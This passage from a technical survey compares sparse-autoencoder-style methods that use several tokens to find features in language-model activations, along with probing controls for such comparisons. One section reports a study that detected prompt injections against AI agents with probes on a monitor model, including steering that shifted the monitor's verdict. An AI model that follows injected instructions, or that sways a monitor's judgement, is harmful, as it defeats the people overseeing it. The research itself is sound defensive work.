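| Minimal pairs | The two classes differ in topic, style or length |
| Split by document | The test data contains near-copies of training data |
| Control task with random labels | The probe has simply memorised words or word pairs |
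| Conditional probing | The activations add nothing to a simpler baseline |

Token identity needs a separate check because it accounts for so much of an activation. An SAE feature that seems to track a label may be tracking a particular word. *Tokenized SAEs* describes an SAE with a lookup table that holds one learned vector per vocabulary item. The SAE adds the current token's vector directly to its reconstruction, so its features only have to supply the rest. Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions increases the model's loss, and in Pythia 1.4B the table reduced this increase by 41% at layer 12, 32% at layer 16 and 22% at layer 20. These SAEs had trained on only 70 million tokens, but a table with no access to context clearly captures a good deal of what an SAE has to reconstruct.

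In the name and city texts, the token-identity probe should stay at 50% at every position. At the embedding layer, the mean and the shuffled window should also give 50%, because the four versions contain the same words. A higher score means the data has a mistake. At later layers, the mean and the shuffled window can legitimately score higher because attention has mixed information across positions. The position of the first name is a useful check at any layer. The model computes that activation before any city has appeared, so a probe there can't beat chance unless information about the label leaks.

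The first and third versions form a minimal pair because they differ only in which city comes first. Researchers can count how often the probe scores the "yes" text higher than its "no" counterpart. This comparison cancels out the effect of anything the two texts share.

All four versions of a set should go into the same split. Otherwise a probe that memorises the set can do worse than chance, because if a "yes" version is in the test data and the other three are in the training data, two of those three have the answer "no".

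In running text, a careless split between training and test data usually raises the score instead. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) put the output of artificial processes in a model's prompt and trained probes to track each process's hidden state. Neighbouring positions have similar hidden states, so a random split places test positions near very similar training positions. The team therefore also tested probes on a later stretch of the text than the one used for training, and on separate sequences. Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median $R^2$ (the share of variance the probe explains) was 0.986 with the random split, 0.970 with the later stretch and 0.976 with separate sequences. But for one slowly changing process in Qwen3.5-9B, $R^2$ fell from 0.88 to 0.64 and 0.74 respectively.

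### Control tasks

A flexible probe can score well by learning a table of words and answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can only learn these labels word by word. They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task *selectivity*. On ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, the results were:

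| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random ones | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network's extra 0.1 points on the real task came with a much greater capacity to memorise.

Another experiment used labels that involve two words, where the probe must find the word that a given word depends on syntactically. In the control version, each word type is randomly assigned to point always to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence. A probe that multiplies the two activations scored 89.0% on real syntax and 82.4% on the control. A neural network probe scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so it did better on the random task. Window probes need this kind of flexibility, so the control is more important for them than for linear probes on one position.

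The syntax control still depends on the identity of one word. A closer control for names and cities would assign a random answer to each combination of first name and first city, and repeat the combination in several texts. This control needs its own data split, with combinations shared between training and test. Hewitt and Liang note that accuracy on a control task can't exceed the share of test words already present in training, plus chance on the rest. If training and test had no combinations in common, even a probe that memorised everything would score near chance and look selective.

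*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses one for parts of speech. But the score on a control task depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the task for every word it has stored. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. A low score can therefore mean that word identity is hard to read from those activations. Selectivity is more useful for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing layers or models.

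### Conditional probing

Researchers often measure what activations add to a baseline, such as word embeddings, by subtracting the baseline's probing score from the activations' score. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, show that this difference can miss information the activations add. Suppose a layer encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "walk," which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are unambiguous, so the layer scores worse than the embeddings, even though it encodes the information they lack.

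Their solution is to give the baseline to both probes. One receives the baseline $B$ and the representation $\phi$ side by side, while the other receives $B$ and a row of zeros:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; \phi]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0])$$

If the score is the negative log loss, this estimates the $\mathcal{V}$-information that $\phi$ adds to $B$. For RoBERTa, simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information decays in later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the embeddings decays, while the part that comes from context persists into much deeper layers.

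The cross-token gain has the same form, with the best single activation as $B$ and the rest of the window as $\phi$. Researchers can also use the words of the window as $B$, which exposes a weakness in the name and city task. A probe with product terms can answer from the words alone, just by combining which name and which city come first, so it will score 100% at the embedding layer, before the model has computed anything. The task still requires two positions at that layer, but a high score at a later layer wouldn't show that the model has linked Alice to Paris.

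A harder version of the task uses the wording "Alice and Bob are friends. The former lives in Paris and the latter lives in Rome." Swapping the names, the cities, or "former" and "latter" changes who lives where. The three swaps give eight versions with the same words, and knowing any two of the choices leaves the answer at 50–50. A probe limited to products of two numbers therefore stays at chance when given only the words. It can succeed once the model has combined "former" and "Paris" into a single code, which the probe can multiply by the code for the first name. Any improvement over the words alone therefore depends on something the model computed.

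### Reading the pattern of scores

The accuracies below are made up for illustration. The last column is for a probe that receives only the number of times each word occurs.

| Where the answer is | Best name position | Best city position | Whole window | Gain | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a name | 94% | 60% | 95% | 1 | 50% |
| At a city | 58% | 94% | 95% | 1 | 50% |
| Only in the pair | 51% | 52% | 93% | 41 | 50% |
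| In word statistics | 77% | 80% | 88% | 8 | 88% |

With causal attention, the activation at a name can encode the answer only if a city came before it, as in "Paris is home to Alice" or at the second name in the original texts. In "Alice lives in Paris", the answer is more likely to be encoded at the city. A model that marks the name and the city with matching tags, like the binding IDs of Feng and Steinhardt, could instead produce the third pattern.

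The last row comes from unbalanced data, for instance when texts with the answer "yes" mention Rome less often. The gain is positive because several weak clues are better than one, but word counts alone predict the answer as well as the window does. If every score is near 50%, the probe may be too weak or the model may not encode the answer.

### Hidden Markov tasks with an exact answer

In natural text, researchers rarely know the best score a probe could reach. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the variables governing natural discourse have no ground-truth labels. A hidden Markov process avoids both problems. It has a hidden state that changes at random from step to step, and each token depends on that state.

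Let the state be 0 or 1. It stays the same from one token to the next with probability 0.95, and each token matches the state with probability 0.7. The label is the state at the last token. An ideal observer keeps a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. With the belief written as a row vector $\eta$, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ as the probability of moving from state $i$ to $j$ and emitting token $x$, the update is

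$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the result adds up to 1. Starting from 50%, a first token of 1 raises the belief in state 1 to 70%. The chance of a switch lowers it to 68% before the next token arrives. Another 1 then raises it to 83%, while a 0 lowers it to 48%.

Adding up over all possible sequences gives the best accuracy that anyone can achieve from the last few tokens:

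| Tokens available | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 70.0% | 70.0% | 75.7% | 75.8% | 77.6% |

The second token adds nothing because the newest token is always slightly better evidence than the one before it, so the best guess follows the newest even when the two disagree. With three tokens, the two older ones can together outweigh the newest. A window of five can therefore gain up to 7.6 points at the embedding layer. All of this gain comes from combining noisy evidence about a persistent state, so the task tests persistence and doesn't require multi-token features.

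After attention, an activation may also contain evidence from before the window, so a single position could beat the figures in the table. The correct ceiling is then the one calculated from the full history. The label also has to concern the last position of the window. If it concerned an earlier position, the window would include later tokens that the model had no access to at that position, and this alone could produce a gain.

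### Belief states in trained models

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on processes of this kind, including Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. They calculated the exact belief state for every input and fitted a linear map to it from the 64 numbers of the final-layer activation at each position. The true beliefs form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle, and the map reproduced it. The map still reproduced the fractal when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they fitted the map to randomly shuffled pairs of activations and beliefs, it sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

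The belief state depends on the whole history, but a probe can read it from a single position, as it can the topic of a long news story. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information between positions to build the belief state. A probe that reads several positions is therefore more likely to outperform a single-position probe at layers where the belief state is still incomplete.

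Another process builds the two-bit example of joint-only information into the text. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Shai and colleagues found that no single layer's activations represented this process's belief state well, but the concatenated activations from all layers at one position did. Researchers who compare a window with one layer at a time could therefore mistake information spread across layers for information spread across positions. A stricter version of the gain addresses this by giving the single-position probe the activations from every layer.

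Balcells and colleagues extended these experiments to six pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B, using 20,000-token sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov processes with alphabets of two or three letters. Linear probes at single positions recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99. As a control, they generated sequences whose tokens were independent or depended only on the previous one, and trained probes to predict the belief that the full process would assign given the last few tokens. In three of the four families, these probes also did surprisingly well. A single activation must therefore contain enough information about recent tokens to approximate the belief, even if the model isn't tracking a hidden state. Probes did better on sequences from the full process for most settings, which is evidence that the models do more than retain recent tokens.

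*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea generated 400,000 short documents with Gemma-2-2B, steering the model at each token along one of eight SAE directions. The active direction followed a hidden Markov process with a 0.95 probability of staying the same. An ideal observer with access to the steered model's token probabilities identified the active direction 76.2% of the time. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the documents, and the best single-layer probe reached 57.7% accuracy, where chance is 12.5%.

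The 18.5-point difference is the most that a window ending at the same token could add. The actual gain may be much smaller, since the trained model was never given the observer's token probabilities and may not contain the missing information anywhere. The probe reads one activation at a time, so its score can't show how large the gain would be. A second transformer, trained on text where the active direction jumped to any of the other seven instead of to a neighbour, still reached about 52% on the same documents. Most of the probe's success therefore doesn't depend on the transformer having learned which directions follow each other.

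### Synthetic activations and synthetic text

Researchers can also construct the activations themselves, without a language model, for example as sums of chosen feature directions with some noise. No attention has mixed the positions, so each activation contains exactly what the researchers put there, and they can calculate in advance the gain from reading a window instead of a single position. If a window method fails on such data, the method itself is at fault. If it succeeds, it can find cross-token structure, but this doesn't show that a trained model contains any.

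Training a model on synthetic text keeps the exact labels but lets attention move the information between positions, so researchers have to measure the gain at each layer. Shai and colleagues trained models this way, as did Cagnetta and Acevedo with the Random Hierarchy Model. Benchmarks with synthetic tasks, such as TempBench from *Crosscoding Through Time*, are easier to interpret when their descriptions state which of these approaches they use.

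### Does the filter favour window methods?

Keeping only the tasks with a positive gain seems to bias the comparison toward window methods. These methods encode several activations, and on every remaining task, several activations predict the label better than one. An average over these tasks would overstate how well window methods do on a typical label.

The usual reply is that a test for multi-token features needs labels that depend on several positions, because other labels can't detect those features. The filter also uses probes on raw activations, not on the dictionaries being compared. A window dictionary can still fail if it leaves out the relevant information, and a per-token SAE can still succeed if the final probe is allowed to combine its features across positions. This justifies using the filter to test whether a method finds multi-token features when they are present, but not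 to rank methods overall. Researchers should therefore report results on single-position tasks alongside those that pass the filter, with separate averages.

Researchers should also report how many candidate tasks they tried. If 200 candidates have no real gain, about five will have 95% intervals entirely above zero by chance, and the measured gains of those five will all be too high. Retesting on new texts would rule out most of them. If only six of the 200 pass that second test, a window method could win on all six and still make no difference on most of the labels the researchers thought worth trying.

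## Feature extractors that use several tokens, and how they were tested

Six recent methods use neighbouring tokens to find features in a model's activations. One changes only the training loss, so its trained encoder still takes a single activation as input. The other five let several positions influence the features, through attention, a running average, a mean over a passage or a shared code for a window. Most published tests use labels that one activation could encode, so a better score usually doesn't show that a method has found multi-token features.

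### Temporal SAEs and their training loss

The Temporal SAE (Bhalla et al., ICLR 2026) is based on the assumption that topic and meaning change slowly over a text, while grammar and word choice change from token to token. Its dictionary has about 16,000 features. The first 20% are called high-level and the rest low-level. Part of the loss comes from the Matryoshka design, which trains the high-level features to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and all the features to reconstruct it together. The low-level features therefore learn what the high-level ones leave out.

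The new part of the loss compares adjacent tokens. Bhalla and colleagues load activations in pairs, each with a token and the one before it, and shuffle the pairs so that a batch mixes many texts. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the strengths of the high-level features at the later token of pair $i$, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity, which is 1 for features in the same proportions and 0 for no features in common. The loss for pair $i$ is

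$$-\log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_j \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

A second term does the same with the two tokens' roles reversed. The loss is *contrastive* because it rewards similarity within a pair and penalises similarity between pairs.

In a batch of two pairs, if a token's high-level features have a similarity of 0.9 with those of its own neighbour and 0.1 with those of the neighbour in the other pair, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.37$. If the high-level features are the same at every token of every text, both similarities are 1 and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A loss that only penalised differences between neighbours would be at its minimum for these useless constant features.

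After training, the encoder reads one activation at a time, like any standard SAE, so none of its features can be multi-token features. Its gains therefore concern contextual features.

### Probes for topic, question and part of speech

To see what the features represent, Bhalla and colleagues took the last 20 tokens of questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They trained probes on individual tokens to predict the question's category (such as "High School European History"), which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. The sparse probes used 1, 5, 10 or 20 features.

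On Gemma-2-2B, the Temporal SAE did clearly better than Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on the category and the question, and about as well on part of speech. The pattern was the same for Pythia-160M and for texts from Wikipedia and a web corpus. The plots also include probes on the raw activation at the same position, but none on a window of activations, so the cross-token gain for these labels is unknown.

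The question label is also close to the training objective. The contrastive loss rewards features that distinguish a token's own text from the others in the batch, and the probe measures much the same ability. The probe's training and test tokens have to come from the same questions, since it can't learn to recognise a question that isn't in its training data. Anything that stays constant over the last 20 tokens will therefore help the probe. The category label is more independent of the training objective because many questions share a category.

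Bhalla and colleagues then changed parts of the Temporal SAE's design on Pythia-160M. The table shows how much each result changed relative to the normal Temporal SAE, with five features per probe.

| Variant | Category | Question | Part of speech | Variance explained | Share of features ever active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast with a random recent token | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
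| 50% high-level features | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 10% high-level features | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Squared difference between neighbours as the loss | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.06 |

The variant in the last row, which the paper labels "No Contrastive", still pulls neighbouring tokens together and drops only the comparison with other texts. Much of the Temporal SAE's strength on categories and questions therefore seems to come from telling texts apart, rather than from smoothness alone.

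Bhalla and colleagues conclude that a larger high-level group favours context over grammar. The 50% variant fits this conclusion, but the 10% variant gained 0.01 accuracy on the question label when it should have lost some. The table has no error bars, so differences of that size may be noise.

The two groups of features are also less specialised than their names suggest. The high-level group contains more information about category and question, as intended. But according to an appendix, information about parts of speech is spread equally over both groups, so training didn't keep grammar out of the high-level features. In the Matryoshka SAE, almost all the information the probes could use was in the first group.

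Bhalla and colleagues demonstrated contextual features on a text that joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a maths question. They plotted the eight most active features. Different features switched on and off near the joins, but some stayed active in a later, unrelated passage. The encoder reads only the current activation, so the activations in the later passage probably still encode the earlier one.

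### Steering with Temporal SAE features

Steering means strengthening a feature while the model generates text, to see whether the text changes accordingly. Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with 30 features at nine strengths between 10 and 15,000. Llama-3.3-70B graded each output from 0 to 3 on how strongly it contained the feature's concept, and separately on its coherence.

The Temporal SAE offered a better trade-off between the two grades than the researchers' own Matryoshka SAE and a public one from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features. In one example of strong steering with medical research features, the text remained a readable case report with the Temporal SAE but broke down into repeated digits with the Matryoshka SAE.

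The Temporal SAE's advantage over the public SAE may come partly from the descriptions used for grading. The grader checked each output against the description of the feature that produced it, and some descriptions were harder to match than others. For instance, the Temporal SAE's feature for "book titles and authors" was compared with a public SAE feature for "references to books in a series or trilogies". Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their own Matryoshka SAE is a fairer comparison because its descriptions are broader.

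They attribute the result to high-level features, but seven of the steered features may be low-level. The high-level group is the first 20% of the dictionary's 16,384 features, ending at about number 3,277. If the list of steered features uses the same numbering as the method, the low-level ones include "vaccines" (number 10,213) and "hope and related words" (6,988). Separate results for the two groups would show whether the contrastive loss is responsible.

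Steering also suits features that stay active, because it usually strengthens the same direction throughout a text. It can show that a persistent direction affects what the model writes, but a direction can do this without combining information from several positions.

The features also helped explain a dataset of human preferences between pairs of chatbot responses. Temporal SAE features for quotations and for formal language, averaged over each response, were stronger in the responses people rejected. Bhalla and colleagues attributed this to length, because rejected responses averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38. The top features of the Matryoshka SAE included "specific bicycle components", which had no obvious connection to the data. Counting tokens would also have revealed the length difference, but the features gave a reason to check for it.

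### Predictable and novel parts of an activation

The *Temporal Feature Analyzer*, from the ICLR 2026 paper by Lubana and colleagues, does use other positions when it encodes a token. It divides the activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new:

$$\hat{x}_t = D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})$$

Both codes use the same dictionary $D$. To compute the predictable code $z_{p,t}$, an attention layer compares the current activation with all earlier ones and takes a weighted average of their codes. A standard sparse encoder then describes what is left:

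$$z_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^{\top}(x_t - D z_{p,t})\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ keeps only the strongest features. The sparsity limit applies only to the novel code, so the predictable code can use any number of features. This relaxes the assumption, which Lubana and colleagues criticise in standard SAEs, that features at different positions are independent. The method still assumes that the novel parts are independent.

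The attention weights depend on both the current activation and each earlier one, so the method can, in principle, combine positions nonlinearly. A relation such as who lives where would require this.

On web text, a Temporal Feature Analyzer for Gemma-2-2B had the same reconstruction error as a BatchTopK SAE (0.139). Its predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by vector length, but explained only 17% of the variance on its own. The novel part explained 66%. A component that is large but changes little from token to token would produce this pattern.

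The division into two parts worked best about halfway through a model. At layer 26 of a Llama model, around 81% of the way through, the predictable part no longer dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that deep layers discard context they don't need for the next token, in which case a standard SAE may be the right tool for those layers.

### Stories, ambiguous sentences and random graphs

If the predictable code follows the events of a story, it should be similar at tokens from the same event. Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear event boundaries and computed the cosine similarity between the codes at pairs of tokens. Predictable codes were much more similar within events than across them. Novel codes and standard SAE codes had low similarity in both cases.

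Tokens from the same event are also closer together, and this alone could produce a large difference. Suppose the predictable code were simply the average of the last 30 token codes, with no relation between those codes. Two positions $\tau$ tokens apart would then share $30 - \tau$ of the 30 codes, so their similarity would be about $1 - \tau/30$, or zero beyond 30 tokens. For two neighbouring events of 30 tokens each, the average similarity comes to

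$$\text{same event: } 0.66 \qquad\qquad \text{different events: } 0.17$$

even though the averages contain no information about events. Subtracting the mean code of the story, as Lubana and colleagues did, would lower both figures without closing the gap. A fairer comparison would use only pairs the same distance apart.

The similarity maps from Lubana and colleagues are better evidence. A moving average would produce a smooth band around the diagonal, but the maps for the predictable code have blocks, and an automatic clustering of the codes roughly recovers the events. However, a model that follows the story may encode the current event at every position, so a probe could also read it from a single activation. Lubana and colleagues compared their codes with SAE codes, but not with probes for the event on single raw activations.

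A second test uses *garden-path sentences*, which lead readers towards the wrong grammatical structure. In "The old man the boat", "man" first looks like a noun but is the verb. Lubana and colleagues generated 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the codes over the subject, the verb and the object, then measured how similar these averages were.

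Before the object appears, the model has no way to determine which reading is correct. The researchers therefore expected the similarity between subject and verb to be about the same in ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, and lower than the similarity between verb and object. The predictable code was nearly unchanged between the two kinds of sentence, while the novel and SAE codes varied a lot.

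They interpret this as a correct parse, but the evidence is indirect. A code that mostly reflected position rather than the words would also be the same in both kinds of sentence. A direct test would train a probe to predict whether "man" is a verb. Because of causal attention, the activation at "man" can't contain information from "the boat", which comes later. The probe would therefore have to use a later position, where a single activation might already contain the answer.

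The third test has the clearest connection to structure across tokens. Lubana and colleagues gave the model a random walk of 500 tokens over a small graph whose nodes are common words, such as "apple" and "car". The model gradually learns which words can follow which. The connections are random, so it can't have memorised them and has to infer them from pairs of words in the prompt.

A two-dimensional projection of the predictable codes clearly showed the graph's layout, while the other codes showed it only partly. Lubana and colleagues also edited the last token's activation to move it to another node. Edits using the predictable code changed the model's next-word predictions as the graph implies for four of nine nodes, while edits using the other codes did so for none.

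However, the graph also appears in the same projection of the raw activations, where each point comes from a single position. The model has to use many positions to learn the graph, but a feature extractor may then need only one to detect it. The predictable code may still make the layout easier to find.

### Temporal crosscoders and TempBench

A *crosscoder* encodes activations from several sources into one sparse code. *fmxcoders* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the sources are a model's layers and the code must reconstruct the activations from every layer. An unrelated 2025 paper whose title also begins *Crosscoding Through Time* applies crosscoders to checkpoints from a model's training, with separate encoder and decoder weights for each checkpoint.

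The *Crosscoding Through Time* listed on the site of the ICML 2026 conference applies them to positions in a text. In the usual crosscoder form, a window of $m$ tokens would have a single code $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} W_E^{(i)} x_i + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_i = W_D^{(i)} z + b^{(i)}$$

Each feature then has a separate direction for every position in the window, which suits ordered patterns. For example, a feature for "patrolling" could combine the direction for `pat` at one position with the direction for `rolling` at the next.

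A shared code can also make joint-only information readable. Take the two independent bits from earlier, with $a$ at one position and $b$ at the next. A per-token dictionary needs one feature for each bit, and on average one feature is active. A window dictionary could instead have these three:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

One feature is active when only $a$ is 1, another when only $b$ is 1, and a third when both are. Together they reconstruct both bits exactly, with an average of only 0.75 features active. Sparsity therefore favours the window dictionary if there is room for the extra feature. Adding the first two features gives the label "exactly one", so a linear probe can read it. A per-token SAE can't produce these features if each position encodes only its own bit, because it applies the ReLU before the two positions are combined.

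A trained crosscoder may not use this. In crosscoders across layers, *fmxcoders* found that only one or two layers on average determine whether a feature is active, even though the decoder's weights are spread evenly over all layers. A temporal crosscoder could have the same weakness, with features that appear to span a window but respond to only one token. Researchers could check for this by zeroing each position's contribution to the encoder sum in turn and measuring how much the feature's strength changes.

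The paper's benchmark, TempBench, contains two synthetic and four real-world settings. The temporal crosscoder beat conventional and other temporal architectures in both synthetic settings and two of the real-world ones. The abstract doesn't name the tasks or the rival methods, and it gives no scores for single-position probes. Without these details, readers can't check whether using several tokens improved the results. It also isn't clear whether the synthetic settings use constructed activations or a model trained on artificial text.

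The most prominent result is about *backtracking*, where a model reasoning step by step abandons one line of thought and tries another. According to the abstract, temporal crosscoders detect backtracking at a 40% higher rate than conventional SAEs and are 15% more effective at inducing it. If a conventional SAE detected half of all cases, "40% higher" would mean 70% if the increase is relative, or 90% if it is in percentage points. The false alarm rate also matters, because a detector that fires more often will catch more cases.

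Some evidence suggests that backtracking doesn't require a multi-token feature. *Reasoning finetuning repurposes latent representations* describes a single direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a model without special training in reasoning. The direction comes from the average activation over five tokens, starting 12 tokens before a sentence that backtracks. Adding it to the activations of a reasoning model derived from Llama makes that model backtrack. According to the abstract published by MATS, a research training programme, the same direction doesn't induce backtracking in the original Llama.

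The experiment suggests that the relevant information persists along one direction over several tokens, although a direction that can cause a behaviour isn't necessarily a good detector of it. If so, a window method could detect backtracking more reliably by averaging noisy copies of that information. Two controls would help to settle this: a probe on the best single position, and a conventional SAE whose features are averaged over the same window.

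### Persistent SAEs and learned timescales

The Temporal SAE and the Temporal Feature Analyzer both decide in advance which part of the code represents context. Luo and colleagues object to this and let training choose a timescale for each feature. Their Persistent SAE first encodes each activation separately, giving feature $j$ a strength $a_j^{(t)}$ at position $t$. It then updates a running average:

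$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

The decoder reconstructs the activation from $h$ instead of $a$. Each feature has its own learned $\lambda_j$, capped at 0.999. If the feature doesn't fire again, a fraction $\lambda_j^{\tau}$ of its state remains after $\tau$ tokens. After 350 tokens, that is about 70% for $\lambda_j = 0.999$, 3% for 0.99, and practically nothing for 0.9.

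The Persistent SAE adds only one number per feature, about 16,000 in total, while Luo and colleagues put the attention module of the Temporal Feature Analyzer at about a billion parameters. The Persistent SAE reconstructs activations about as well as standard SAEs do. On Gemma-2-2B, it and the BatchTopK SAE both explain 73% of the variance.

Most features learned short timescales. Luo and colleagues call the 1% of features with the largest $\lambda_j$ slow and the half with the smallest $\lambda_j$ fast. Fast features fire relatively often on nouns, and slow ones on punctuation and conjunctions. This fits earlier evidence that information about the preceding text collects at punctuation and conjunctions. In an automatic test, a language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict where the feature fires. On Gemma-2-2B, the fast features scored 0.89 and the slow ones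 0.79.

To test whether slow features track the subject of a text, they joined MMLU passages from different subjects and trained a linear probe to predict the current subject at each token. Using the slowest features first worked nearly as well as choosing features using the subject labels. For the same number of features, random features, the fastest features and the baseline SAEs all did much worse.

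This is a good way to find features about subjects without labels. But the subject persists through a passage, and the slow features average over many of its tokens, while the fast features' states and the baseline SAEs' codes mostly or entirely reflect the current token. Averaging alone can produce a large gain, as in the earlier majority-vote example. Luo and colleagues did add running averages to an already trained SAE, and report that learning the features and timescales together worked better. For the subject task, the most informative comparison would average the standard SAE's features in the same way as the slow features.

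Their other main test was on *prompt injection*, in which text from an email or web page contains hidden instructions for an AI agent. They used records of agents working in banking, travel and office settings, and included only attacks that had failed, so that a probe couldn't simply detect the harmful action. They ran each record through Gemma-2-2B, which served as an outside monitor. They trained a probe at the last token of the untrusted text, then applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later.

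Fast features and standard SAEs gave the strongest signal at first, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later positions, where slow features kept a clearer signal. All the probes, including one on the raw activations, were trained only at the first position, so the test measures whether the model keeps representing the injection in the same way over distance. If the model later represents it along a different direction, a probe trained at the first position fails, even though one trained at the later position might succeed. Retraining the probe at each distance would show whether the information is still readable there.

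Luo and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lasting signal. The running average retains some of the original activation, and the same features may fire again because the model still encodes the injection. If they do fire again, a later activation would contain the evidence on its own.

They also asked the monitor whether an injection had occurred, and changed its activation at the last token of the question. Directions based on slow features had the largest and most consistent effect on its preference for "yes" over "no", while those based on standard SAE features had small or negative effects. The directions can therefore influence the monitor's answer. But the experiment changed one activation at one position, so it doesn't show that the monitor uses a running average like the one in the Persistent SAE.

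The design also limits which structures the method can represent. The method computes each feature from a single activation, then averages that feature's strength separately from the others. In the two-bit example, the state can contain $a$ and $b$, but no feature can represent "exactly one" unless the model has already computed it at a single position.

### Averages over turns and chunks

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* averages activations over one turn of a conversation, meaning a single message from the user or the assistant, before encoding them with an SAE. The SAE describes each turn with about 128 features, regardless of the turn's length.

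The experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a million chatbot conversations, which contained about 1.58 million turns and 266 million tokens, or roughly 168 tokens per turn. In a turn of that length, a code that occurs at only one token contributes less than 1% of its original strength to the mean, while one present at every token keeps its full strength. The method therefore strongly favours codes that persist across the turn. Averaging also discards the order in which codes occur.

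The paper also tests two designs that describe both turns and tokens. The decoupled version trains one SAE on the mean and another on each token's deviation from it. The nested version uses a single SAE in which one group of features must also reconstruct the mean. The table gives the squared error relative to the squared length of the input, so a model that always outputs zero would score 1.

| SAE | Error on the mean of a turn | Error on individual activations |
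|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested, equal groups | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The turn-averaged SAE is useless for individual activations, but the nested one does nearly as well as each specialist on its own task.

In the paper's main result, a language model judged that turn-averaged features described a turn's general characteristics more completely than per-token features did. Averaging also simplifies attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other and the output, because each feature appears once per turn instead of once per token.

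One example shows why this needn't involve multi-token features. An assistant had written that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95 (the answer is 88). The turn-averaged SAE had active features for incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the standard per-token SAE had active features only for digits and numerical reasoning. The nested SAE also had features for incorrect answers, even though it encoded each token's activation separately in this comparison. So activations at individual positions contained the information that the answer was wrong, or at least that it resembled typical wrong answers. The standard SAE may lack a feature for this, or the feature may have been too weak to be among the 128 with the highest total strength. The examples were also chosen by hand to illustrate the contrast.

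An SAE trained on turns and one trained on tokens differ in their number of training examples as well as their input. *Beyond Token Scale* partly avoids this problem by keeping the token stream fixed when it trains chunk-level SAEs. It separates the benefit of pooling a chunk from the benefit of predicting a neighbouring passage. Only the second requires features that carry information from one passage to another, and even those may be contextual features that a single activation fully encodes.

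### Inputs and single-position ceilings compared

The last column of the table shows whether the tests included a single-position ceiling, the best score of a probe that reads one raw activation.

| Method | Input when encoding | Structure targeted | Single-position ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | One activation | Contextual features that persist | Partly: raw activations at the same position, but no window probe |
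| Temporal Feature Analyzer | Current and all earlier activations | Context that predicts the current activation | No: the story and garden-path tests compare codes with SAE codes |
| Temporal crosscoder | A window of activations | Local and temporal features | None given in the abstract |
| Persistent SAE | Current activation and running averages of past features | Persistence over learned timescales | Partly: raw activations in the injection test, without retraining at later positions |
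| Turn-averaged SAE | Mean activation over a turn | Characteristics of a whole turn | Not in the main comparison, which uses a language model's judgement |
| Chunk-level SAE | A chunk of text | Pooled content and links to neighbouring passages | Not established; the design compares chunk lengths |

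## Baselines, sparsity budgets and noise in comparisons of features

Once a task has a clear cross-token gain, researchers can use it to compare a window dictionary with a per-token SAE. The window dictionary could still score higher for reasons unrelated to multi-token features. The researchers may have pooled the SAE's features badly, allowed the two dictionaries different numbers of active features, or had a lucky training run. The highest-scoring feature may also respond to a few particular words instead of the structure the label describes.

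### Probes on raw activations

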